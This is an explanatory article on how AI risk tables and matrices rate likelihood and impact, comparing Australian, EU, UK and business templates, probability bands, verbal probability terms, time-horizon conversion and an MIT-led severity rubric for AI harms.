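# AI risk tables: how likelihood and impact ratings are built, and what to do when data are missing

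## What an AI risk table is and where it is used

An AI risk table lists ways in which artificial intelligence could cause harm and rates each one for likelihood and severity. Government departments fill in such tables before they start using an AI system. Companies that train large AI models rate risks in the same way when they report to regulators, and researchers do it to compare very different dangers. The ratings usually come from scales with a few ranked levels, and a rule, often a coloured grid, turns each pair of ratings into a single priority.

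AI risk tables pair likelihood with impact because a common definition of risk combines the two. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses the definition in the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, where risk combines the probability that a harm occurs with its severity. Terms vary between documents, but in these tables "likelihood" and "probability" mean much the same thing, as do "impact", "severity" and "consequence".

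### What a row holds

Suppose a government agency plans a chatbot that answers questions about social security. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), written for Australian federal officials, gives such a chatbot as an example of possible unfairness, because vulnerable people may find it harder than others to access the technology it runs on. One row of a risk table for the chatbot might look like this (the ratings are invented).

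| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Time horizon | Risk score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with poor internet access fail to get benefit information they are entitled to | Possible | Moderate | First 12 months after launch | Medium | User testing; complaints about the existing website |

The first cell names a harm specific enough that someone could later say whether it happened. "Chatbot fairness" would not qualify, because it is a topic and can't be given a probability. The likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs within the time horizon, here a year. Many tables state one horizon for all rows in a heading or note instead of giving it a column. The rater judges impact by assuming the harm has happened and rating how bad it is, so a terrible but far-fetched event gets a high impact and a low likelihood.

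The risk score is derived from the two ratings before it by a rule. The evidence column is the one most often missing from tables, though Australian officials have to explain each rating in writing and should record the assumptions behind it. In the 2024 pilot of the Australian procedure, the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment* suggested a limit of 200 words per risk.

A reader also needs to know which safeguards the raters took into account. *Inherent risk* is the level of risk with only the standard safeguards in place. *Residual risk* is what remains after new safeguards are added. In the pilot, officials considered planned safeguards from the start, but under the 2025 guidance they rate the inherent risk first. The same chatbot could therefore have scored lower on the 2024 form than on the 2025 form.

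### Registers and matrices

People use "risk table" for two different things. A *risk register* is a list with one row per risk, like the row above. A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, and each cell has a priority or a colour. The matrix is a lookup rule that contains no risks until someone fills it in, so the same grid can serve a hospital's chatbot and a tax office's fraud detector.

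A risk register doesn't have to include ratings. Gipiškis and colleagues catalogue sources of risk from general-purpose AI (models that can perform a broad range of tasks) so that safety engineers can check that they have overlooked nothing. They do not suggest that the entries are all equally likely or severe, and they leave that analysis to the catalogue's users. The risk assessment tool from IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, includes both a register and a risk table. Its "AI Risk Library" is a register sorted by category. In the last step, the user plots every identified risk on a heat map, with likelihood on the horizontal axis, impact on the vertical, and red, yellow and green for high, medium and low risk. Black and blue bubbles on the map show scores for the "velocity" of a risk and how vulnerable the organisation is to it.

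### Four types of scale

How a rating can be used depends on the type of scale it comes from. The standard classification comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946). He wrote it in response to a British committee that had debated for seven years, without agreement, whether human sensations such as loudness can be measured. Stevens proposed calling any assignment of numerals to things by a consistent rule "measurement", and then distinguishing kinds of measurement. He classified scales by how freely their numbers can be replaced with others without losing the information the scale records.

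| Scale | Everyday example | What the values allow | Permitted change of numbers | Where it turns up in a risk table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football players | Telling same from different; counting; finding the most common class | Any one-for-one swap | Row number, risk category |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | All of the above, plus ranking; medians and percentiles | Any change that keeps the order | "Unlikely", "possible", "likely" |
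| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | All of the above, plus comparing differences; means and standard deviations | Multiply by a positive constant and add a constant | Calendar date of the assessment |
| Ratio | Length | All of the above, plus statements such as "twice as long" | Multiply by a positive constant | People harmed, euros lost |

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an interval-scale conversion, x′ = ax + b. It moves the zero point, so 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10. Converting inches to feet only multiplies, x′ = ax, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is still twice as long in feet.

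Most ratings in AI risk tables are ordinal, including those written as numbers from 1 to 5. Suppose three raters give risk A levels 1, 3 and 5, and risk B levels 3, 3 and 4. The mean is 3 for A and about 3.3 for B, so B seems worse. If we rename the top level from 5 to 10, the order of the levels stays the same, so nothing has changed on an ordinal scale. But the mean for A rises to about 4.7, and A now seems worse. The median is 3 for both risks under either set of numbers.

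Stevens wrote that most of the scales psychologists use are ordinal, that taking means of them anyway often leads to fruitful results, and that outlawing the practice "would probably serve no good purpose". The size of the error depends on how unequal the steps between levels are. Statisticians have disputed the typology itself. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that it takes no account of several decades of work in data analysis. For risk tables, the typology is still useful as a warning about arithmetic, particularly about multiplying a likelihood level by an impact level, which ranks alone don't justify.

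### Words, numbers and the ground between

A second vocabulary, common in official documents, sorts ratings by how much they rely on numbers. A *qualitative* rating uses only words, such as "possible" for the likelihood of the chatbot's harm and "moderate" for its impact. A *quantitative* rating uses real units, such as a 20 to 30% chance that more than 5,000 people miss a payment within a year. A *semi-quantitative* rating uses ranked levels that carry numbers or stand for numerical ranges. For example, the likelihood table in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice*, part of the 2024 pilot, defines "likely" as a probability of 61–90% and "rare" as less than 5%.

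A numerical rating is quantitative only if someone has stated what range of probabilities or losses each number stands for. Otherwise, a "4" on a five-level scale is a label, like "high."

### The Australian matrix

Australian government policy requires federal agencies to carry out impact assessments for many uses of AI. The Digital Transformation Agency published the current version of the policy on 1 December 2025 and gave agencies until 15 December 2026 to put the requirement into practice. The policy covers a use of AI if, for example, its failure could do more than insignificant harm, or if it will materially influence administrative decisions that affect people.

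The official in charge of the assessment rates eight risks, including unfair discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to public confidence in government. For each risk, the official picks a likelihood rating and a consequence rating, then looks up the result in a matrix. This matrix is from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, which predates the current policy. The current procedure has the same five consequence ratings and three possible results.

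| Consequence | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Major | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Severe | Medium | High | High | High | High |

Of the 25 cells, 6 are low, 11 medium and 8 high. A risk whose consequence is judged major or severe is never rated low, however unlikely the harm. The chatbot's risk, judged "possible" and "moderate", is rated medium. It would still be medium if the official lowered the likelihood to "unlikely", and would be low only at "rare". If the official raised the consequence by one step, to "major", the risk would be high.

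Written descriptions help officials choose the consequence word. For access to government services, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* to the guidance describes a moderate consequence as considerable difficulty for "a modest number of users", with frustration and delay. A severe consequence affects most users and makes essential services inaccessible for extended periods. Officials who disagree or are unsure about a rating must choose the higher one, and the highest of the eight ratings becomes the rating for the whole project.

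That overall rating determines what the agency has to do next. If all eight risks are low, a second official can approve the project and the assessment ends there. If even one is medium, the agency has to carry out a full assessment, change the project until every rating is low, or give it up. For a high rating, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* also requires supervision by a board or a senior executive and, once the agency decides to deploy, a report to the Digital Transformation Agency and a review at least every 12 months. Raising a chatbot's consequence rating by one step, from "moderate" to "major", can be enough to require supervision by a board.

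### The formats in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union leaves the choice of format much more open. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for companies whose models pose "systemic risk" (roughly, risk to public health, safety or fundamental rights across a whole society). Gipiškis and colleagues note that the AI Act presumes such risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it have been in force since 2 August 2025, and ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as the default way for a company to show that it complies.

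Companies that sign undertake to estimate the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk they have identified. They may express the estimate as a "risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution, or in other adequate formats", and it may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code has three examples:

- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical";
- a matrix entry in words, such as "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high";
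- a matrix entry in numbers, with a percentage range for the probability and a range in euros for the damage.

These formats carry different amounts of information. A reader who sees only a score of "critical" cannot tell whether it means a probable harm of moderate size or an improbable catastrophe. A matrix entry shows likelihood and impact separately. A probability distribution covers every possible size of loss, for example a 90% chance of no damage in a given year, a 9% chance of damage up to 10 million euros and a 1% chance of anything above that. A regulator can then see how much of the risk lies in rare, very large losses, which a single matrix cell cannot show.

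The estimate is also less directly tied to the decision than in Australia. A company that follows the Code reports its estimates to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, before it puts a model on the market. The company decides whether the risk is acceptable mainly by using tiers that it defines in advance by what the model can do. Risk estimates may form part of those tiers, and the company must allow a safety margin for the uncertainty in its assessment.

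### Why people use tables, and what an empty cell is

Nobody can investigate every possible harm with equal care, so anyone responsible for an AI system has to rank harms, and a table makes the ranking visible. IndiaAI presents its heat map as a way for organisations to decide which risks to deal with first. Under the EU Code, the depth of an assessment should be proportional to the risk.

People also turn to risk tables when they lack data on past harms. A motor insurer can calculate how often accidents happen from past records. Many harms from AI have no such records, because the systems are new or the harm has never occurred. The Code acknowledges that for some systemic risks the scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. Someone who cannot calculate a frequency can still rate a harm "unlikely", which fills in enough of the row to sort it with the others.

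Sometimes a cell in the table is empty because no one has supplied a likelihood or impact rating, perhaps for lack of data or because nobody looked. An empty cell needs a decision because a matrix lookup requires both ratings. An Australian official with seven low ratings and one blank cannot establish that all eight risks are low, and the rule about choosing the higher rating helps only when the official is already deciding between two ratings.

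An agency that lacks the information for a rating could enter a number anyway, or leave the gap visible when it makes its decision. The Queensland Government's *Foundational AI risk assessment* favours the second option. It says officials should point out gaps in knowledge to decision-makers so that they can put suitable controls in place.

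## Likelihood scales and time horizons

Anyone who builds a likelihood scale for AI risks has to define the event, including which version of it they mean, and set the time period before choosing the number of levels, their boundaries and their names. Suitable boundaries depend on the event. A lowest level of "under 10%" may be fine for delays to a software project but useless for the collapse of a power grid.

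### The event, the period and the scenario

An event usually needs a threshold to be specific enough to rate. For the social security chatbot, "more than 1,000 people miss a payment because of a wrong answer" is much better than "the chatbot gives wrong answers", which is true of every chatbot.

Many tables skip this step. *AI Risk Assessment Guide* (Jackson, 2026) offers businesses a five-level template with a sample row for a customer support chatbot. The row lists the risk that the model "may produce biased responses for non-English speakers" and rates its likelihood at level 3, or 31–60%. It's unclear what that percentage refers to. It is probably far too low for the chance that the chatbot ever gives a biased answer, and it looks far too high for the share of conversations that contain one. It might be about right for the chance that an audit finds a bias within a year, but neither an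 audit nor a time period appears in the row.

A vague event can also distort how people read the likelihood attached to it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probability the word "likely" conveyed in different sentences about the climate. Respondents gave higher probabilities for a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than for one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. The sentences also differ in other ways, such as the severity of what they describe, so vagueness may not fully explain the gap. The paper's advice to define events as precisely as possible would still improve many AI risk tables, which often list "loss of control" and "large-scale misuse" with no threshold.

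The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the newest public version of its assessment of the most serious risks facing the country, is a useful model for choosing the period a likelihood rating covers. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the government judges the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but uses two years for malicious risks such as cyber attacks because those threats can change much more quickly. An MIT-led study of expert ratings of AI risks also uses five years. In the register, a likelihood rating is the chance that the event happens at least once in the period, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* specifies for an earlier edition.

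AI templates often don't state the period a likelihood rating covers. Jackson's likelihood scale has percentages but no period, and the scale in the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public-sector teams that build, buy or run AI systems, has no period either. One team might rate likelihood over a three-month pilot and another over the ten years they expect to run a system, and both would be following the instructions.

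Even when the event and period are clear, a risk can vary in severity. A pandemic may infect 5% of the population or 50%, and the milder version is usually more likely. The UK therefore sets a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and rates the likelihood of that scenario. According to a government method note published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario must be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on evidence such as datasets or historical precedent. Without such a scenario, the assessment could compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. The 2026 scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen assumes that up to half the population falls ill. Its 5–25% likelihood applies only to that scenario and would be too low for pandemics in general.

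AI risk tables also need an assumption about how AI will develop during the period. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five possible futures. According to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), they range from slower progress and less disruption than expected to progress that takes off within four years. Two raters who agree on everything else may disagree about the likelihood of an AI-enabled cyber attack if one assumes the slow future and the other assumes the fast one. They can either rate the risk separately for each future or weight the futures and give one overall probability. The table should record which method they used.

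### How many levels

Jackson's template, the UK toolkit and the Register all use five levels, largely by convention. Krisper (2021) notes in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that fewer levels are easier to judge, while a scale of 10 or 100 looks almost continuous. Raters can choose a neutral middle level if the number of levels is odd, but must lean one way if it is even.

Krisper also notes that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and suggests adding a more extreme level than the rater is expected to need. This bias could seriously distort ratings of AI catastrophes. Suppose a rater believes a disaster has a probability of 0.1% but is reluctant to tick the lowest box. On Jackson's scale the next box starts at 10%, so choosing it would overstate the rater's own estimate by a factor of at least 100.

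### Band edges

Here are the three sets of bands side by side. Jackson's percentages are typical of business templates, and the Australian pilot form in the previous section used the same 61–90% range for "likely".

| Level | Business template (Jackson) | UK AI toolkit | National Risk Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10% | Under 5% | Under 0.2% |
| 2 | 10–30% | 5–20% | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 31–60% | 20–50% | 1–5% |
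| 4 | 61–90% | 50–80% | 5–25% |
| 5 | Over 90% | Over 80% | Over 25% |
| Period | None stated | None stated | 5 years; 2 for malicious risks |

The likelihood bands have small gaps and overlaps at their edges. A probability of 30.5% belongs to no band in the template, and one of exactly 20% belongs to two in the toolkit. These hardly matter when people are guessing to the nearest 10%, though they can cause errors in a spreadsheet.

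The more serious differences show up when we place the same probability on each scale.

| Probability | Template | Toolkit | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% (one in a thousand) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 8% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 15% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 40% | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 70% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 95% | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The template puts every probability under 10% into one level. If an AI company adds a safeguard that cuts the probability of a catastrophic accident eightyfold, from 8% to 0.1%, the template's rating stays at 1, while the rating on the Register's scale falls from 4 to 1. Even a pandemic, which the UK government considers one of the most significant risks the country faces, could count as "rare" under the template if its probability is below 10%, in the lower part of the Register's 5–25% band.

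The Register's bands lose information at both ends. The top band covers everything above 25%, so a 30% risk and a 95% risk get the same level. The Cabinet Office says it starts the top band that low because all the risks in its assessment are relatively unlikely. That works for national emergencies but would be a poor fit for the agency with the chatbot, which needs to know whether a problem is possible or practically certain.

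The Register gives the same lowest likelihood rating to a one-in-a-thousand risk and a one-in-a-million risk. This is acceptable for most emergencies, but for a harm that could kill a large part of humanity, a 1,000-fold difference in likelihood might decide whether a government acts. Adding four levels in the same proportions would lower the bottom threshold to about three in a million. The extra levels would be useful only if raters could tell such probabilities apart, which they may not be able to do for a harm that has never happened.

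No single set of edges suits every use, then, and the UK government itself uses different ones for projects and for national emergencies. The trouble starts when people compare level numbers across tables. A 3% risk is level 1 in the AI toolkit and level 3 in the Register. (Edges can also change which of two risks ranks higher once a rule combines likelihood with impact.)

The Register's likelihood scale is also easy to misread because each band is five times higher than the one below, as Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) point out in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*. Someone who sees levels 2 and 4 might assume that the level 4 risk is twice as likely, when it is about 25 times as likely. Sutherland and colleagues note that even specialists struggle with such scales. In one survey of professional ecologists, 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic axes, compared with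 93% for ordinary axes.

They tested some remedies in two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. Participants compared two invented flood risks and answered questions such as which risk's likelihood had fallen more. Labelling the five levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 helped people understand the matrix. The benefit of making the cells larger towards the high end was less clear. The participants were members of the public with little time to get used to the format, so the new labels may help less for someone who works with a matrix every week. But the labels are easy to change, and many readers of AI risk tables also use them only occasionally.

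### AI in the National Risk Register

The Register gives AI no likelihood level of its own. The UK government separates acute risks, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, from chronic risks, which erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. It classes the evolving impact of AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses it using a different method than for acute risks.

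The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* uses that method for 26 long-term risks. It omits the usual probabilistic assessment on the grounds that such risks are "systemic and enduring". The AI entry describes evidence, vulnerabilities and possible futures without likelihood scores. In the short term, for example, AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media. Over the longer term, the amount of job displacement is uncertain, and countries may enter an AI arms race.

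AI still affects the Register's numbers indirectly. The officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks feed into it, and the government notes that AI can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled attackers carry them out. So the likelihood given for a cyber attack already includes some of the danger from AI, but readers cannot separate that part from the rest.

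This approach seems reasonable for gradual changes. Job displacement doesn't occur at a particular moment, so its probability would depend entirely on an arbitrary threshold. The approach is less convincing for sudden AI accidents. If an AI system disabled a payment network for a week, the event would be as easy to date as a flood, and one could write a worst-case scenario for it and set a period over which to assess its likelihood. In February 2026, a minister was asked in a written parliamentary question whether the next Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In reply, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to the chronic classification in the 2025 edition. The July 2026 edition kept that classification.

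### Words for the levels

Most readers of a table remember the word in the cell and forget the percentages in the key. The usual words are the five in the Australian matrix, from "rare" to "almost certain", and they are vague. The UK toolkit describes "unlikely" as "unlikely but possible" and "possible" as "possible to occur at some time", so an event with a one-in-a-million chance fits both.

Words can also blur distinctions that the bands preserve. British intelligence analysts use a yardstick to turn percentages into phrases. According to the news site The Record, which reported on an earlier edition of the Register, the yardstick uses "remote chance" for anything from 0 to 5%. That phrase covers the Register's three lowest levels.

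The best evidence on how people read such words comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines seven phrases by probability, including "unlikely" (under 33%) and "very unlikely" (under 10%). Budescu and colleagues recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few reworded. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to give their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence.

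The first of four groups saw the sentences alone. The second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The third saw the IPCC's percentage range next to the phrase in every sentence, and the fourth saw a narrower range within the official one. These are the median best estimates, with the groups paired by whether their sentences contained percentages.

| Phrase | IPCC definition | No percentages in the sentence | Percentages in the sentence |
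|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without percentages, the typical volunteer read "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as the same probability. Access to a table of definitions made little difference. In the group that could open the table, 52% gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay completely above 10%, compared with 51% in the group that had no table. Putting percentages in the sentence itself worked better, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the official range, down from 53%.

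Part of the confusion may come from the wording, because one of the "very unlikely" sentences was about heat waves *not* continuing to become more frequent, and a double negative can be misread. But later work found a similar shift towards the middle of the scale with plain sentences. Fordham University, where Budescu works, summarised a study of over 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries. Most of them took "very likely", in a sentence about heat waves becoming more frequent, to mean around 70%. Adding numbers to the words doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reported that the public took "very unlikely" to mean 41% on average.

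These volunteers were interpreting other people's ratings, so the experiments didn't measure how consistently trained officials choose a word. They do suggest how a minister or a journalist might misread a rating. Since the errors pull towards 50%, they are worst for rare catastrophes. An expert who thinks an AI disaster has a 3% probability may write "very unlikely" and leave the reader thinking the probability is one in three.

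Budescu and colleagues recommend putting the range beside the word every time and using words with a common stem, as in "very unlikely, unlikely, likely, very likely". They also suggest letting authors narrow the range when the evidence is good enough. A rater using the Register's bands could write "level 3 (2–4%)" instead of the full 1–5%. Volunteers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves, so readers seem to notice the extra precision.

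### Converting one period into another

Two tables with different periods can't be compared until someone converts their probabilities. There is a simple formula if the probability is the same every year and the years are independent of each other. Let p be the probability that the event happens in any one year. The probability that it doesn't happen that year is 1 − p, and the probability that it doesn't happen for T years in a row is (1 − p)^T. The probability that it happens at least once is whatever remains:

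P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^T

An event with a yearly probability of 2% has a 9.6% chance of happening at least once in five years (1 − 0.98^5) and a 33% chance in twenty years. Multiplying 2% by 20 would give 40%, which is too high because it counts a period with two events twice.

| Period | Probability of at least one event | Register's bands | Toolkit's bands | Template's bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
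| 1 year | 2% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 years | 9.6% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 years | 33% | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The same danger is level 3, 4 or 5 on the Register's bands, depending only on the period considered. On the template, it is at the lowest level for periods of up to five years and "possible" over twenty years. Readers therefore learn very little from a likelihood level with no stated period, and the lack of one is the main weakness of both the template and the UK toolkit.

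The formula can be rearranged to give the annual probability, p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). The Register uses the same likelihood bands for malicious risks, which it assesses over two years, and non-malicious risks, which it assesses over five. A 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year, while a 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, so a cyber attack can be about two and a half times as likely per year as a flood rated at the same level. The Cabinet Office nevertheless says the shared bands allow like-for-like comparison.

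For AI systems, counting uses is often more natural than counting years. Suppose that one chatbot conversation in 10,000 leads to a missed payment, and that the chatbot holds 50,000 conversations in its first year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one missed payment is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or 99.3%. Because even a very low error rate can make it nearly certain that someone gets hurt, the event being rated needs a threshold, such as "more than 1,000 people".

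### When the yearly probability changes

The formula assumes that next year will be like this year. For earthquakes that is often a tolerable assumption. For AI it is doubtful, because the systems improve, more people use them, and defences improve as well. If the yearly probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the calculation has to use each of them:

P(T) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_T)

If the probability is 2% in the first year and doubles annually, to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, the five-year probability is 51%, compared with 9.6% if it stays at 2%. If good safeguards halve it every year instead, the five-year probability is 3.8%. On the Register's bands, these are levels 5, 4 and 3 respectively. All three cases have the same probability in the first year, so we can't tell from a record of the past twelve months which one we are in.

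Uncertainty about p causes a different problem when a harm depends on a mechanism that may not exist, as some AI harms do. Suppose a rater gives an 80% chance that a certain kind of failure is impossible, and a 20% chance that it is possible with a yearly probability of 10%. The probability for the first year is 2%, as before. Over twenty years it is 17.6%, because there is an 80% chance that the failure can never happen. The simple formula overstates this risk at 33%, and someone who has only the one-year figure can't tell.

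Asking experts about each period that matters is therefore safer than asking about one year and extrapolating, though it takes them a little more time.

Ratings also go out of date. Suppose that in December 2026 an agency gives a risk a yearly probability of 2%, which is 9.6% over five years, or level 4. When a new official opens the table in December 2029, the event has not happened and only two years of the period are left. Even if the yearly probability is still 2%, the chance of an event in those two years is 4%, which is level 3. With AI, the yearly probability has probably changed too.

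A likelihood rating needs an expiry date as well as a period it covers, and for AI the expiry date should usually come long before the period ends. The UK government warns that an AI system has no "final version" to assess, and suggests reassessing risks when a team updates the underlying model or completes a test release. Jackson includes a review date in each row, and calls for a full reassessment after any material change to the model, its data or the regulations. A review date is useful but weaker than an expiry date, because if the owner forgets the review, the old rating stays in the table and looks current, whereas an expired rating counts as an empty cell until someone replaces it.

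### AI at two and ten years

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, AI's rank depends heavily on the time horizon. The Forum surveyed leaders and experts in August and September 2025 about 33 global risks over the next two and ten years. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th on the two-year list and 5th on the ten-year list, the largest rise of any risk.

| Risk | Rank over 2 years | Rank over 10 years |
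|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | 33 | 25 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 |
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1 | 19 |

The World Economic Forum asked respondents to estimate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk on a scale from 1 to 7. It ranked the risks by simple averages, and 1,105 people rated at least one risk. Because the question mixes likelihood and impact, someone who thinks that an AI catastrophe would be terrible but can't happen within two years might reasonably answer 1 or 7. The results therefore don't show that respondents think an AI disaster is unlikely before 2028 and likely by 2036.

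The survey's one question about likelihood asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came 8th, chosen by 4% of respondents, according to the World Economic Forum. It ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten. The three ranks can't be read together as a forecast, because the first counts people's top choices and the other two average everyone's scores. A risk that intensely worries a small group can rank high by the first method and low by the second.

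The Forum attributes the low two-year rank to respondents seeing AI risks as relatively distant, or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. If the second reason is right, the time horizon explains only some of the gap. A respondent who worries about AI-generated propaganda in the next election could count that worry under misinformation, which ranks 2nd, and rate AI lower as a result. The survey can't separate the two explanations because "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" covers many events that also belong to other rows.

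## Impact scales

A flood and a cyber attack can be rated on the same percentage bands for likelihood because both have a probability, but their impacts have no common unit. Impacts can include deaths, financial losses, leaked medical records or rigged elections, so someone has to decide which amounts of each are equally bad before a table can rank the risks together.

Most tables compare different kinds of harm using a rubric, a grid with one column for each kind of harm and one row for each impact level. Each cell contains an anchor, a description of that kind of harm at that level. Raters look down the relevant column for the anchor that best matches the harm they are rating. Whoever wrote the grid has already made the difficult comparison between unlike harms by choosing which anchors to put in the same row.

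### Five levels and ten areas of harm

The MIT-led study mentioned earlier, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used one unusually ambitious scale for 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. The scale has columns for physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The physical and financial columns follow.

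| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | None, or less than $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no loss of life | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

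In the privacy column, levels 2 to 4 depend on how many people a breach of identifiable data affects: up to 1,000 for level 2, up to 1 million for level 3 and more than 1 million for level 4. Level 5 is a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy. The column for democratic norms has no numerical thresholds. It runs from slight irregularities through election interference (level 2), systematic voter suppression (level 3) and an authoritarian takeover (level 4) to global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in" (level 5), meaning authoritarian rule that nobody can end.

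The columns are based on a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET distinguishes tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they cannot observe directly or which has no material effect. This is why only some columns have numbers. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* (2023) left the severity and spread of harm to future versions, so Saeri and colleagues adapted the five levels partly from a set of severity scales by the researcher Simon Mylius. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes using a severity scale of this kind, also built on CSET's categories, to rate reports of individual AI incidents.

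A scale for incidents may not work for whole categories of risk. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a closely related rubric, states that its ratings miss diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. The experts in the MIT-led study had to rate such harms, worldwide and over five years.

Many harms fall into several columns. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told the experts to use the highest level that applied. For example, an AI-assisted attack on a hospital group would be rated level 4 if it cost $50 million (level 3), killed three patients (level 3) and exposed the identifiable records of 2 million people (level 4).

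This rule is quick, and it keeps a grave harm from being averaged away with nine mild ones. It also means that harms never add up. An attack that reached level 4 in all ten columns would get the same rating as the hospital attack. Adding a column can only raise a rating, so scores from rubrics with different numbers of columns aren't quite comparable. (The incident tracker now has 13, after adding psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation.) A single column with low thresholds can also decide the result. The financial column is the most likely to do so, since money is the easiest harm to count, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have concentrated on it.

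### The missing $90 billion

A loss of $50 billion has no level in the rubric, because level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion. The property column has the same gap.

The gap arose when Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for level 5 without changing level 4. In an earlier draft, level 5 began at $10 billion. Six experts tested that draft while thinking aloud, and they objected that this was too low for a catastrophe. The researchers agreed, because estimates of the annual damage from cybercrime already exceeded that figure and research on global catastrophes tends to start at $100 billion or more. They considered adding a sixth level to fill the gap, but decided that it would make the experts' task harder without making the results much more precise.

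That is a fair reason not to add a level, but extending level 4 to $100 billion would have closed the gap without one. The gap matters because the experts spread 100 percentage points over the five levels for each risk, to show how likely each level was. An expert who saw a 30% chance of a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion had to put those 30 points under "severe" or "catastrophic", with no instruction about which. One expert asked in a written comment which level to use. Saeri and colleagues concede that small changes to the anchors could move some risks across the 10% threshold they use to compare probabilities of catastrophe.

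The new threshold may not have solved the original problem either. The experts were rating harm over five years, and several noted in their comments that $100 billion over five years is only $20 billion a year. One wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already cost more than that, and another said the same of cyber attacks involving AI. If they are right, those risks already reach level 5, "catastrophic", which also includes the end of humanity.

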